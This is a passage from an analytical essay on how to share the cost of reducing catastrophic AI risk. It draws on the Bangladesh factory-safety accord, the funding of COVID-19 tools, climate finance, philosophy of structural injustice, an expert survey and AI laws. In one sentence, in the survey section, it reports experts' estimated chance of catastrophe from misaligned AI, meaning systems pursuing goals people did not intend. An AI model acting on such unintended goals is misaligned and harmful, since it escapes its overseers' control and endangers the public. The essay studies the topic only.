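| Equal mix | No, 5 short | More than capacity or benefit alone | A little | Hardly, and the parties must agree on weights |
| Causal share with top-up | Yes | Hard on A | As for causal share | Hardly |
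| Equal sacrifice | Depends on the unit | Among similar parties | Only with an earlier baseline | With difficulty |

Some of these scores don't depend on the numbers chosen. Charging by spare money always funds the bill if the parties have enough between them, and it never charges B more for adding to the risk unless the risk also makes B richer. Any other rule can leave a party with a share it cannot pay.

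These results depend on the invented numbers. The causal rule falls short because B has little money and the bill is large. If the remedy cost 30 units, B would owe 15 and could pay it, so no one would need to make up a shortfall. The benefit rule covers the whole bill only because B gains so little from AI. If B made a fifth of the total gains, it would owe 20 and leave 5 unpaid. The capacity and benefit rules produce nearly the same bill for A, and nearly the same bill for B, because wealth and gains go together in the example. They often do for companies but need not for a state.

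The causal shares would be the hardest figures to obtain in practice, and an error in them would matter less to B than to the others. With the top-up, B pays 15 whether its share of the risk is 15% or 90%. But if the true shares were 60% for A and 30% for B, A's bill would be 64.7 instead of 51.1, and S's would be 3.9 instead of 9.2. A would therefore have a strong interest in showing that B is more dangerous than A, and A probably has more money to spend on experts.

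## What happened when duties were shared by capacity or benefit

In the invented example, the hardest problem arose when C could pay but refused. Judging by three attempts to share real costs, refusal is also a common problem in practice. Clothing brands agreed to pay for factory inspections in Bangladesh, a COVID-19 programme asked governments to pay for vaccines, tests and treatments, and rich countries promised poorer ones money to deal with climate change. Where anyone fixed individual shares, they depended on how much each party bought, how rich it was or what it stood to gain, and nobody had to settle first who was at fault.

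### Factory safety in Bangladesh

The five garment factories in Rana Plaza made clothes for companies including Walmart, J.C. Penney, Primark and Inditex, which owns Zara. Nearly all of these companies had safety standards for suppliers and used their own staff or commercial auditors to check factories (Partners for Dignity & Rights, *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, 2020), but the checks did not keep workers out of a cracked building.

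Labour groups had been negotiating with brands over a stricter scheme since at least 2011. Gap helped to write it, but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the groups in the talks. The building collapsed six months later. The agreement that followed, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), is dated 13 May 2013, 19 days after the collapse. Its first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 it included 220 brands, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the scheme's own history.

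Signing was voluntary, but companies that signed took on duties that the unions could enforce. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on a steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee had 21 days to decide a complaint. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, and a court in the company's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision. An independent inspector had to make every effort to get all the factories inspected within two years, and had to publish each report within six weeks. If a factory refused to make repairs, the brands that used it had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

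The companies shared the cost of all this in proportion to the volume of clothing each had made in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year per company. Leaving aside the cap and the minimum fees, a brand that placed 4% of the group's orders owed 4% of the budget. The text does not mention Rana Plaza, and a brand that had never used the building paid on the same scale as one that had.

Order volume is a good basis for a charge because it tends to rise with almost every ground on which a philosopher might divide responsibility. A company that buys more shirts usually gains more from cheap sewing, has more workers making its goods, has more influence over factory owners and can afford more. The brands could therefore set their shares using only the order books they already kept, without having to agree on weights for contribution, benefit and capacity, as A, B, C and S would.

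The fee is not proportional to purchases for the largest buyers. The International Accord (2023), the body that now runs the scheme, set a fee of $350,000 for 2021–22 for any company that bought at least $500 million of clothing a year from Bangladesh. The top fee for the Bangladesh programme in 2026 is $84,000, according to its *2023 Bangladesh CSSP Annual Signatory Fees Year 3* (2025). The top fee for the international agreement, which also covers Pakistan, is $57,750, calculated from a separate table from the International Accord (2025). A company that owes both top fees pays $141,750, less than 0.03% of what it spends on the clothes, and a company that buys ten times as much pays the same amount.

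Below the top band, the fee also depends on how many factories a company uses. A company that buys between $250 million and $500 million a year pays $52,000 for the Bangladesh programme if it uses 50 factories or fewer, and $72,000 if it uses 80 or more. This is close to charging by contribution, since inspectors have to visit each extra factory.

The fees paid for inspectors and trainers, not for fire doors and stronger columns. Factory owners had to make the repairs, and the brands had to agree prices that made repairs "financially feasible", or lend money, invest or pay for the work themselves. This addresses the problem of the subcontractor who cannot afford to do better, though a brand and a factory could argue for a long time about what is feasible. The brands also promised to keep up their orders with their main suppliers for two years, if this was commercially viable. Workers were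 to keep their jobs and regular pay for up to six months while a factory was closed for repairs.

By May 2018, according to the scheme's history, these efforts had "significantly contributed to safer workplaces for over 2 million garment factory workers". This is the organisation's own judgement, and the figure is for workers, not finished repairs. Brands have renewed the scheme several times, which is better evidence that they found it worthwhile, though they may partly have wanted to avoid the publicity of leaving. The accord did not address ordinary wages and covered only the suppliers of companies that signed. Gap and Walmart did not sign and instead helped set up a rival scheme in which unions did not share control.

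The accord dealt with future safety, so a separate fund, chaired by the International Labour Organization, compensated the injured and the families of the dead. The brands had accepted a formula for sharing the cost of inspections, but companies could give the fund as much or as little as they liked. The fund had to wait for donations and reached its $30 million target only in June 2015, more than two years after the collapse.

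The criminal cases moved even more slowly. Bangladeshi police charged the building's owner, Sohel Rana, and dozens of other people with murder in 2015, but the trial stalled for years. A court jailed him in 2017, but for failing to declare his wealth. This counts against relying on liability, though it reflects slow courts as much as any weakness in the idea.

The accord concerned safety, so it doesn't show whether pressure from campaigners leads to job losses. The best-known evidence comes from Indonesia in the 1990s, where activists targeted the suppliers of companies such as Nike. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found large real wage increases in the targeted factories and no significant effect on employment. But profits and investment fell, and smaller factories became more likely to close.

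These findings support Young's campaigners more than their critics, at least for one country and one decade. The brands could have covered the higher wages by paying more for the goods, but if the factories' profits fell, their owners must have borne part of the cost. A worker whose small factory closed may have lost more than she gained, even if other factories hired as many people.

### Fair shares for COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments

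The Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A) was a partnership of health agencies that bought vaccines, tests, treatments and protective equipment for poorer countries. It started in April 2020 by asking for voluntary gifts. Reid-Henry, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) report in *Country Contributions to Global Public Goods for Health* that in its first budget period it raised just over half of the $31.3 billion it first requested, nearly all of it from a few rich countries. By March 2021 only 68 of 203 countries had committed any money, according to *The Responsibility-Sharing of Nation-States and the ACT-Accelerator*.

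The organisers then worked out what each government ought to give. Focus 2030's *Financing the global response to Covid-19* (2021, updated October 2022) describes the formula. It based contributions on the size of a country's economy and its openness to trade, with larger contributions from countries with a high income per head. Openness stood in for benefit, because a country that trades a lot gains more when the world economy recovers. Economic size and income per head measured capacity. Governments already publish all these figures, so the evidence was readily available, which is often not the case when duties are shared by causal contribution.

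ACT-A's budget for the year from October 2021 was $23.4 billion, and the organisers asked 55 governments for $16.8 billion of it. *ACT-A asks 55 countries for $16B amid significant underfunding* (Ravelo, 2022) reports that they expected nearly $6 billion from the United States and 24% of the total from members of the European Union.

The organisers expected some governments to default, so they raised every share by 20%. A programme that needed $100, for example, would ask for $120 and could lose $20, a sixth of what it asked for, and still do everything it planned. Governments that paid therefore covered the defaults in advance, which avoided haggling over each one. But a country that paid in full gave a fifth more than its fair share, to which Miller would object. And a margin of one sixth can absorb many small defaults but not the largest, since the American share was roughly a third of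 the total.

Few governments paid their full share. In the 2020–21 round, Canada, Germany, Kuwait, Norway, Saudi Arabia and Sweden met or exceeded theirs. Ravelo reports that 20 countries gave nothing and another 14 gave 5% of their share or less. In the 2021–22 round, Germany, Norway and Sweden had exceeded their shares by early July 2022, and Canada had pledged to do so, according to WHO (2022). That is three of 55 governments, or four with Canada. The programme was then $11.2 billion short, according to *Public health round-up*, a news column in the World Health Organization's journal. On 3 October, after the budget year had ended, it was still $10.9 billion short, which means few governments can have paid up in the last three months. The programme had received only about 35% of what it asked of governments.

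The programme still raised $23.5 billion, about two-thirds of it for COVAX, its vaccine part, according to an independent evaluation reported in Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’*. But the evaluation also found that the money came too slowly. *The devil’s in the detail* reports that COVAX delivered 344 million of the 2 billion doses it had planned to distribute in 2021, and lists among the causes a lack of cash up front and vaccine hoarding by countries that could afford to buy early. COVAX had delivered 1.72 billion doses by September 2022, but contributions that arrived a year late may not have helped people who caught the disease in the meantime.

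Some of the money was probably not new aid, either. Reid-Henry and colleagues note that rich donor countries gave ACT-A $15.5 billion over two years in which their total aid grew by only 3.5% and 4.4% in real terms. They infer that governments took much of the ACT-A money from other aid. A government that pays its fair share for vaccines by cutting a malaria programme has moved the burden onto people poorer than its taxpayers. This illustrates Caney's point that one cannot apply ability to pay to each problem separately.

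The formula also ignored how countries behaved. *COVAX and the many meanings of sharing* discusses whether Germany paid its fair share, given that it bought up vaccines, declined to share doses early and blocked a temporary change to patent rules. Germany's defenders could say that it paid its share under the formula when most other rich countries did not, and that companies might not have developed vaccines so fast without patents. But whatever the merits of patents, buying up doses during a shortage makes the shortage worse for everyone else. The formula assigned a country the same share whether or not it did this, as would any rule based on capacity.

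### The promise of $100 billion a year

Governments adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this principle, every state has a duty to protect the global environment, but they do not all have to do the same. The summit's declaration says that developed countries have a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. The UN climate convention, which governments signed at the same summit, adds the words "respective capabilities" and says that developed countries should take the lead. Some proposals about AI have since borrowed the principle.

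The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities bases duties on both contribution to the harm and capacity to act, but does not specify how much weight each should have. That helped governments agree on it, because each could stress the ground it preferred. Developing countries have tended to read it as an admission of historical responsibility, while the United States put on record at Rio that it accepted no reading that implied legal liability. A rich country could therefore promise money without conceding that it owed it.

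At the Copenhagen negotiations in 2009, developed countries jointly pledged to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020, and later extended the goal to 2025. Zero Carbon Analytics (2024) points out that the Copenhagen Accord, which contained the goal, was not binding. It also did not divide the sum between countries. In 2022, parties to the UNFCCC, the climate convention, acknowledged in a decision that there was still no common definition of climate finance or common way of counting it.

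The donors first met the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years late. They mobilised $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, according to *Rich nations met $100 bn climate finance goal two years late* (2024). The total rose to $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the official count.

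That count consists mostly of commitments. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, tried to match each commitment to later payments. Of the $101.6 billion that the OECD reports as public finance for 2024, they could trace $60.4 billion as paid. Of the remaining $41 billion, $11.9 billion did not appear in the donors' own project records. The other $29.2 billion is the amount by which commitments exceeded payments, and they think about half of that is still to be paid. The $60.4 billion is best read as a minimum, since some development banks publish no record of payments by project. But a country that meets its target two years late deserves less credit if the money then takes several more years to arrive.

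The goal set no shares for individual countries, so researchers calculated them. *A fair share of climate finance?* (Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues, 2025) divides the $100 billion among 23 developed countries by national income, carbon dioxide emissions since 1990 and population, weighting the three equally. This is similar to the equal mix in the previous section, but with population instead of benefit. By this measure, 15 countries gave their fair share in 2023.

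| Country | Fair share ($ billion) | Given in 2023 ($ billion) | Part of share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.61 | 2.31 | 376% |
| France | 5.30 | 11.99 | 226% |
| Japan | 10.60 | 22.26 | 210% |
| Germany | 8.22 | 14.37 | 175% |
| United Kingdom | 5.85 | 6.06 | 104% |
| Canada | 4.29 | 3.39 | 79% |
| Australia | 3.01 | 1.69 | 56% |
| United States | 44.73 | 18.41 | 41% |
| Greece | 0.77 | 0.17 | 22% |

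Eight countries fell short by a total of about $32.5 billion, and the United States accounted for $26.3 billion of that. The other 15 gave about $30.7 billion more than their shares, so together the 23 came within $2 billion of the full sum. On these figures, the result was unfair to the 15 and convenient for the countries that fell short, as Miller predicted. Different weights would change the size of the US shortfall but not remove it, because the United States has the largest economy, population and emissions of the 23.

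Some of the generosity is also overstated. France and Japan provided about 60% of the excess, and both lend much of their climate finance. Pettinotti and colleagues count loans at face value, though the lender can expect to get much of the money back. A country that gave $1 billion in grants may have given up more than one that lent $3 billion.

The money did not go mainly to the poorest countries, which have done least to warm the climate. According to the OECD, low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, down from a peak in 2022. A rule for sharing costs among donors does not settle who should get the money.

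In 2024 governments agreed on a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, three times the previous one, with developed countries again taking the lead. Developing countries had put their needs at $600 billion or more, according to the Hindustan Times' *Far from meeting developing nations’ needs*. In *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, Gabbatiss (2026) compared donors' earlier pledges of public money with those for the rest of the 2020s and found a fall of about 71%. Only five countries had made new multi-year pledges by November 2026, and the United States had withdrawn. Germany, France and Japan may still announce theirs, and donors may pay more or less than they pledge. Pettinotti and colleagues, writing a year earlier, thought that lending by development banks would probably keep the goal within reach in 2030.

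The list of countries that must pay also dates from the 1990s. The Straits Times' *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says* notes that the official total leaves out China's climate finance because China, the world's second-biggest economy, does not count as a developed country in the UN talks. A principle that refers to capabilities should reflect countries' current capabilities, but the list is fixed, and countries that have grown rich since then have a strong incentive to defend it.

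### Why some paid and others did not

The three arrangements differed in several ways at once.

| | Bangladesh accord | COVID-19 fair shares, 2021–22 | $100 billion climate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 40 companies, later 220 | 55 governments | 23 rich countries |
| Basis of each share | Clothing bought | Size and openness of economy, income per head | None agreed |
| Binding amount for each | Yes, after signing | No | No |
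| Largest single bill | $500,000 a year at first | Nearly $6 billion | About $45 billion a year, on one estimate |
| Outcome | Still running in 2026 | About 35% of the money in time | Two years late |

The largest group here has the best record, although it is often easier to get a few parties to cooperate than many. The share owed by any one party seems to matter more than the number of parties. No brand owed more than $500,000 to the original accord, so the others could manage without any one of them. The United States owed about a third of the COVID-19 money and, on Pettinotti and colleagues' estimate, 45% of the climate money. When it held back, only large donors like France and Japan could plausibly make up the difference.

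Publishing what each party owed did not by itself bring in the money. ACT-A published a figure for every government it asked, and most paid little or nothing. Reid-Henry and colleagues think politicians can justify such spending at home only if they can show that similar countries are paying too. If they are right, a public list may embarrass a lone defaulter but reassure a minister who sees that 50 others have not paid. The climate goal had no official list, yet eight countries gave their fair share every year from 2021 to 2023. They may have acted from conviction, or because they lend a lot anyway.

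Binding terms look more promising, since the accord was the only one of the three in which a party had to pay a stated amount. The stated amount matters because it makes a breach identifiable. Developed countries have a treaty duty to provide climate finance, but without a figure for each country nobody can say which of them is in breach. Binding terms only hold parties that agree to them, though, and since signing the accord was voluntary and Gap and Walmart chose not to, something else has to persuade parties to commit.

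In Bangladesh, the threat of blame probably persuaded brands to sign the accord. They had seen much the same proposal before the collapse, and 40 of them signed within weeks after it, when reporters could link them to the deaths. This seems to count against Young's claim that blame makes people defensive, and it fits better with Barry and Ferracioli's view that campaigners succeeded by accusing companies. But the accord did not require any company to admit fault, and brands might have resisted one that did, as the United States did at Rio. The episode may therefore support using blame to get companies to negotiate but leaving it out of the agreement.

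A more mundane explanation is that the accord was cheap. Half a million dollars is very little for a company that buys $500 million of shirts, whereas a legislature has to vote on $6 billion. Three cases can't separate the effect of the price from the effects of arbitration, publicity or guilt, because the accord had all of them and the other two had few. The cases also leave out every scheme that collapsed before anyone agreed to it, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts fail. They also measure different things, and raising money doesn't guarantee that lives are saved, since a brand can pay its inspection fee on time while the factory's columns keep cracking.

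A fairer comparison would follow the same parties under different terms. This is possible at the World Health Organization, whose member states pay both compulsory contributions, which a formula sets, and voluntary ones. Reid-Henry and colleagues report that members have agreed to raise the compulsory part gradually. If governments pay the compulsory contributions more fully and promptly than the voluntary ones, differences between governments can't be the reason. The reason may still be that they agreed to be bound only for sums they did not mind paying.

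## Who is asked to reduce catastrophic AI risk, and on what ground

Nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, so people who want others to help prevent one have to rely on arguments and estimates. The clothing brands in Bangladesh, by contrast, had seen a building collapse, and the governments that paid for vaccines could count deaths. Several philosophers have applied Young's ideas to AI, but mostly to harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about jobs, loans and medical care.

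### What writers on AI take from Young

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, treat AI bias as a structural injustice, with health care as their main example. Developers tend to choose diseases with plenty of research money and digital records. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. Engineers who build an excellent tool for the better-funded disease may do nothing wrong and still widen the gap between the two groups.

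Lin and Chen think the liability model works badly for AI systems. So many people and technologies contribute to a system that often no one has enough control over its final effects, and even its engineers may be unable to explain its outputs. Lin and Chen therefore use Young's model and conclude that nearly everyone who takes part shares the responsibility, from chief executives and engineers to ordinary people who use the services or let others make the decisions. What each should do depends on Young's four parameters. For example, company leaders and governments have the most power, while members of groups that the systems treat badly can contribute what they know.

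Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, discuss an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' medical costs accurately, and its designers took high costs as a sign of poor health. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

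Himmelreich and Lim argue that the state is not solely responsible for putting such injustices right, even though it already owes its citizens justice, because private companies and billionaires also shape people's prospects. They also argue that people can be responsible for correcting an injustice even if nobody did wrong, because responsibility is different from blame. They add that participants who contributed more to an injustice, or who have more power to end it, may have heavier burdens. Young's parameters include power but not contribution, so Himmelreich and Lim are closer to Miller on this point.

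*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh 2022) adapts the story of Sandy. Mandy is a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has helped to drive up rents. When her landlord evicts her, she applies for a bank loan, which an algorithm now decides. The company has made sure that the algorithm passes a mathematical test of fairness, and Mandy gets the largest loan available. But rents are as high as before, and she will probably end up deep in debt. Kasirzadeh concludes that the company, its designers and its other employees share responsibility for both the algorithm and the conditions around it. She also accepts Nussbaum's point against Young that we sometimes rightly blame people who neglect a forward-looking responsibility.

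Mandy's story supports the liability model more than Kasirzadeh suggests, because she treats the company as the key cause of the trouble. A city could make the company pay towards the housing its staff need without any theory of shared responsibility. In Sandy's case, no single agent was the key cause.

In *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2025), Browne extends Arendt's and Young's idea of political responsibility to AI and reproductive technology. In her first chapter, *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, she asks who is responsible where nobody is liable. She wants to sharpen the line between liability and structural injustice, which recent writers have tended to blur. She also connects people's reliance on AI with Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness, a failure to reflect on what one is taking part in.

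Her chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Ground Truth* calls fault-based rules vital but argues that governments think too little about how AI changes society as a whole. In *Putting the Public into the Public Body* she recommends asking whose interests are at play in such decisions. The book suggests that people could ask this in citizens' assemblies and in public bodies with lay members.

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) comes closest to the subject of catastrophe. It combines Young's ideas with those of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares a responsibility to find and discuss problems and to make sure that somebody has the job of solving them.

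Most of Buddeberg's article concerns injustice. Drawing on fieldwork by James Muldoon and two colleagues, she compares the people who label training data, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, with Young's sweatshop workers. They too work very long hours on short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence. But she says shared responsibility also covers the physical threats from AI, particularly from its military use. She sees a parallel with the nuclear arms race, because each side seems forced to acquire AI weapons in case the other uses them.

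### From present injustice to a possible catastrophe

Some of this reasoning applies well to catastrophic AI risk. Lin and Chen argue that correcting algorithms one by one won't end bias, because the algorithms are only one of its sources. Similarly, a developer that tests its own systems thoroughly does not stop a less careful competitor from releasing a dangerous one. Lin and Chen also warn that leaving the solution to technology companies gives a small group power it hasn't earned. This objection is even stronger when the companies decide how much danger everyone else must live with.

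Young's model doesn't turn a shared duty into particular jobs. Apel's idea helps with this because it makes assigning the jobs part of the duty. If no agency is checking whether new AI systems could help people build weapons, citizens have some responsibility for getting one to do it, but not for doing the checks.

Young wants victims to lead because they know most about the harm, but it is harder to find a role for them in reducing catastrophic AI risk. When a hospital algorithm passes over patients, they can complain, researchers can compare their records with other people's, and the hospital can change the algorithm. But nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and if one is bad enough, nobody will be able to correct the mistake afterwards. The people with the most useful knowledge are those who see AI systems misbehave during development, and most of them work for the developers. The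 closest equivalent to listening to garment workers in Young's sweatshop example may therefore be protecting engineers who report dangers.

Lin and Chen conclude that nearly everyone is responsible. Like McKeown's view that everyone takes part in one global economy, this doesn't help us decide who should act first. We then have to rely mostly on Young's power parameter, which picks out the same few companies and governments as the capacity principle would.

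Buddeberg holds that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success, partly because fighting keeps people aware of the injustice. That is a good reason to keep campaigning for data workers, since a campaign that fails this year may succeed in ten years. But awareness matters much less if a catastrophe happens first. People trying to prevent one have to care a lot about which measures will work and how soon, and Young's model gives them little guidance on either.

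### Whom experts hold responsible

The philosophers reach their lists of responsible agents by argument. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

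The experts considered 24 types of risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

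| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new measures are taken. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. The chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people did not intend, fell by 8 percentage points to 9%.

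The experts' figure for competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems, fell by more than half. If the experts are right, this is among the risks that ordinary measures could reduce most, which suits Young's emphasis on changing the conditions under which everyone acts. But these measures were described in only one sentence in the study, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. Saeri and colleagues also point out that risks with higher starting figures had further to fall.

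The experts then rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and the experts agreed about this most often for risks from unsafe systems or malicious use. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also had medians of 4 or 5 on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI, whether or not they use it, mostly had medians of 2 or 3.

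The vulnerability ratings were almost the reverse. Users and the affected public scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Developers typically scored 3 or 4, since a disaster could bring them lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation. Suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data scored 2 on most risks, with exceptions such as weapons and environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a moral hazard, because the people who decide how much risk to run do not bear most of the harm. Aviation engineers and regulators are in the same position, but the law and public expectations press them to be careful, while comparable pressures in AI are weak or missing.

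One expert wrote that giving responsibility to the affected public "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Gould made much the same complaint about Young's treatment of garment workers. Another expert thought governments had even more responsibility than companies, because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public".

The ratings don't show on what ground the experts chose developers. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by whether an actor should lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and whether it helps to cause the harm, and the experts gave one score for all three. A 5 might therefore mean that developers create the danger, that they are best able to reduce it, or both. The definition resembles Miller's list of ties but leaves out benefit. If the experts had also considered who profits, chipmakers and cloud companies might have scored higher. These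 companies share a category with data suppliers, whose part in the danger is very different.

The study is also unclear about the middle of the scale. In its results, users have at most moderate responsibility, but in its discussion, users and infrastructure providers have moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The experts disagreed most about such actors. Saeri and colleagues think this disagreement is about values rather than facts, because more data could not show how far back along a chain of causes responsibility should reach.

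The probabilities warrant more caution than the ratings. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and may overestimate the danger they study. Nearly four in five came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse event, such as the death of 800 million people. A loss of $100 billion is terrible, but most people wouldn't consider it a threat to humanity's survival. The 24 percentages can't be added because the risks overlap, and one disaster could count under several headings.

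### Whom the law picks out

Lawmakers had to decide who would bear these duties before people agreed on the grounds for them. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The developer can contest this classification, and the European Commission can also apply it to a model below the threshold.

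California's 2025 law covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. They must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's law, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

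The compute threshold mainly tracks expected contribution to risk. More training usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, though the calculations themselves aren't dangerous. The threshold also partly tracks a developer's capacity to reduce risk, because training on this scale is expensive. Its great advantage is that a developer knows roughly how many operations it has used before any disaster happens, when its causal share of that disaster can't yet be known.

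Training compute is still a rough measure. Suppose a developer needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach some dangerous capability today, and better methods halve the requirement every year. In two years another developer could reach the same capability with 5 × 10²⁵, half of California's threshold. Someone could also give a small model some of a large model's abilities by training it on the large model's answers, which takes less compute. And the threshold alone gives developers that cross it no reason to stay close to it, since the same duties apply to a model twice as large.

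A company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its AI is. The $500 million line excuses smaller companies from paperwork they might not be able to afford, so it is based on capacity, and perhaps partly on benefit. But revenue is a poor measure of capacity. A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and sells nothing is below the line, while a company that takes in $600 million and loses money is above it. In the four-party example, the small, reckless developer B could train a very powerful system and still avoid the full set of duties. California's law does keep some duties for B, such as reporting incidents, which is better than excusing it altogether. A better rule would excuse a company from paying for tests but still require the tests to be done.

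None of these thresholds covers the companies that make the chips, rent out the computing power or invest in the developers. One reason to leave them out is that they don't decide how to train or test a model. But a cloud company can detect a very large training run on its own machines, and could be required to report it. A chipmaker may gain as much from the race as any developer. A law that aimed to divide costs according to benefit would start with both.

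Browne's summary of her chapter describes the AI Act as the most comprehensive political attempt to locate or deter those directly responsible for harm from AI. That description fits the Act's fines better than its compute threshold, since a developer who crosses the threshold has duties before anyone is at fault or has been harmed. These duties are fully forward-looking responsibilities, and they consist of definite tasks, which a rule for dividing costs does not provide. Browne's wider complaint still holds, however. The rules apply to each developer separately, and a developer that complies with all of them may still be hurrying because its competitors are.

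Buddeberg argues that citizens must keep examining the rules themselves and not treat them as a fixed standard. European law on AI is a good example of why, because it gives people injured by AI systems less legal help than her account implies. She lists a directive on AI liability among the laws the European Union has adopted, but Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that lawmakers never adopted it.

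### Promises

A company can also acquire a duty by making a promise. Leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and in 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A duty based on a promise does not depend on contribution, benefit or capacity, so a company that signs has a duty to do what it promised even if it adds less to the danger than its competitors.

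Voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them. Meta refused to sign the European code, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. This mattered less than Gap's and Walmart's refusal to sign the accord in Bangladesh, because the AI Act still applied to Meta, which had to show in some other way that it complied. Where no law backs a commitment, nothing binds a developer that refuses to make it, and the developer most likely to refuse may be the one that takes the greatest risks.

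Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary action will be enough, even from companies that mean well. A developer that delays a release or restricts what its system can do bears the whole cost in lost business, while most of the benefit goes to other people. They also fear that competition gives companies a reason to press governments for weaker rules, so that companies and governments, the two groups the experts held most responsible, could both fail.

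A developer could reduce this problem by promising to let outside inspectors into its laboratories, and to delay certain systems if its main competitors do the same. Miller allows such conditions when they are likely to bring others in. The main difficulty is verification, because each company has to know that the others are keeping their word but cannot see their records. Inspectors who reported to all the signatories would help, much as published factory reports let brands in Bangladesh see what the others were doing.

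### States that already have the duty

Governments have a responsibility to protect people because of their role, as a captain has for a ship, even if they have signed no commitment. They also have capacities that no company has, since only they can make rules that bind every developer in a country and punish those who break them. Himmelreich and Lim object to leaving justice to the state because other powerful actors have duties too, but that is no reason for the state to wait for those actors.

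This argument has a legal version. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that a state can be in breach if it fails to regulate the emissions of private companies. What diligence requires depends partly on what a state is able to do. One could extend this to AI and argue that a government must at least supervise companies on its territory if it knows they may endanger people abroad. This remains an argument by analogy, because the court was dealing with environmental harm and had far better evidence than anyone has about AI. But the argument is attractive because states would already have the duty and would need to agree only on how to fulfil it.

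A state that regulates alone may lose business to one that doesn't, which puts it in the same position as Young's subcontractor. Buddeberg reports a worry in Europe that strict rules will let other countries overtake it, and notes that politicians have already scaled back supply-chain laws to stay competitive. This risk is a reason for states to seek an agreement, but a weaker reason to do nothing in the meantime, because many useful measures, such as requiring companies to report accidents, cost very little.

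The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes putting the United Nations at the centre of such an agreement. The researchers who led the work, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, argue that no country can escape the risks or contain them by itself. They want an agreement to clarify who is responsible for what, and to give every country a voice in the rules and an equal chance to develop and use AI. They criticise export controls and other attempts by some countries to keep the technology from others.

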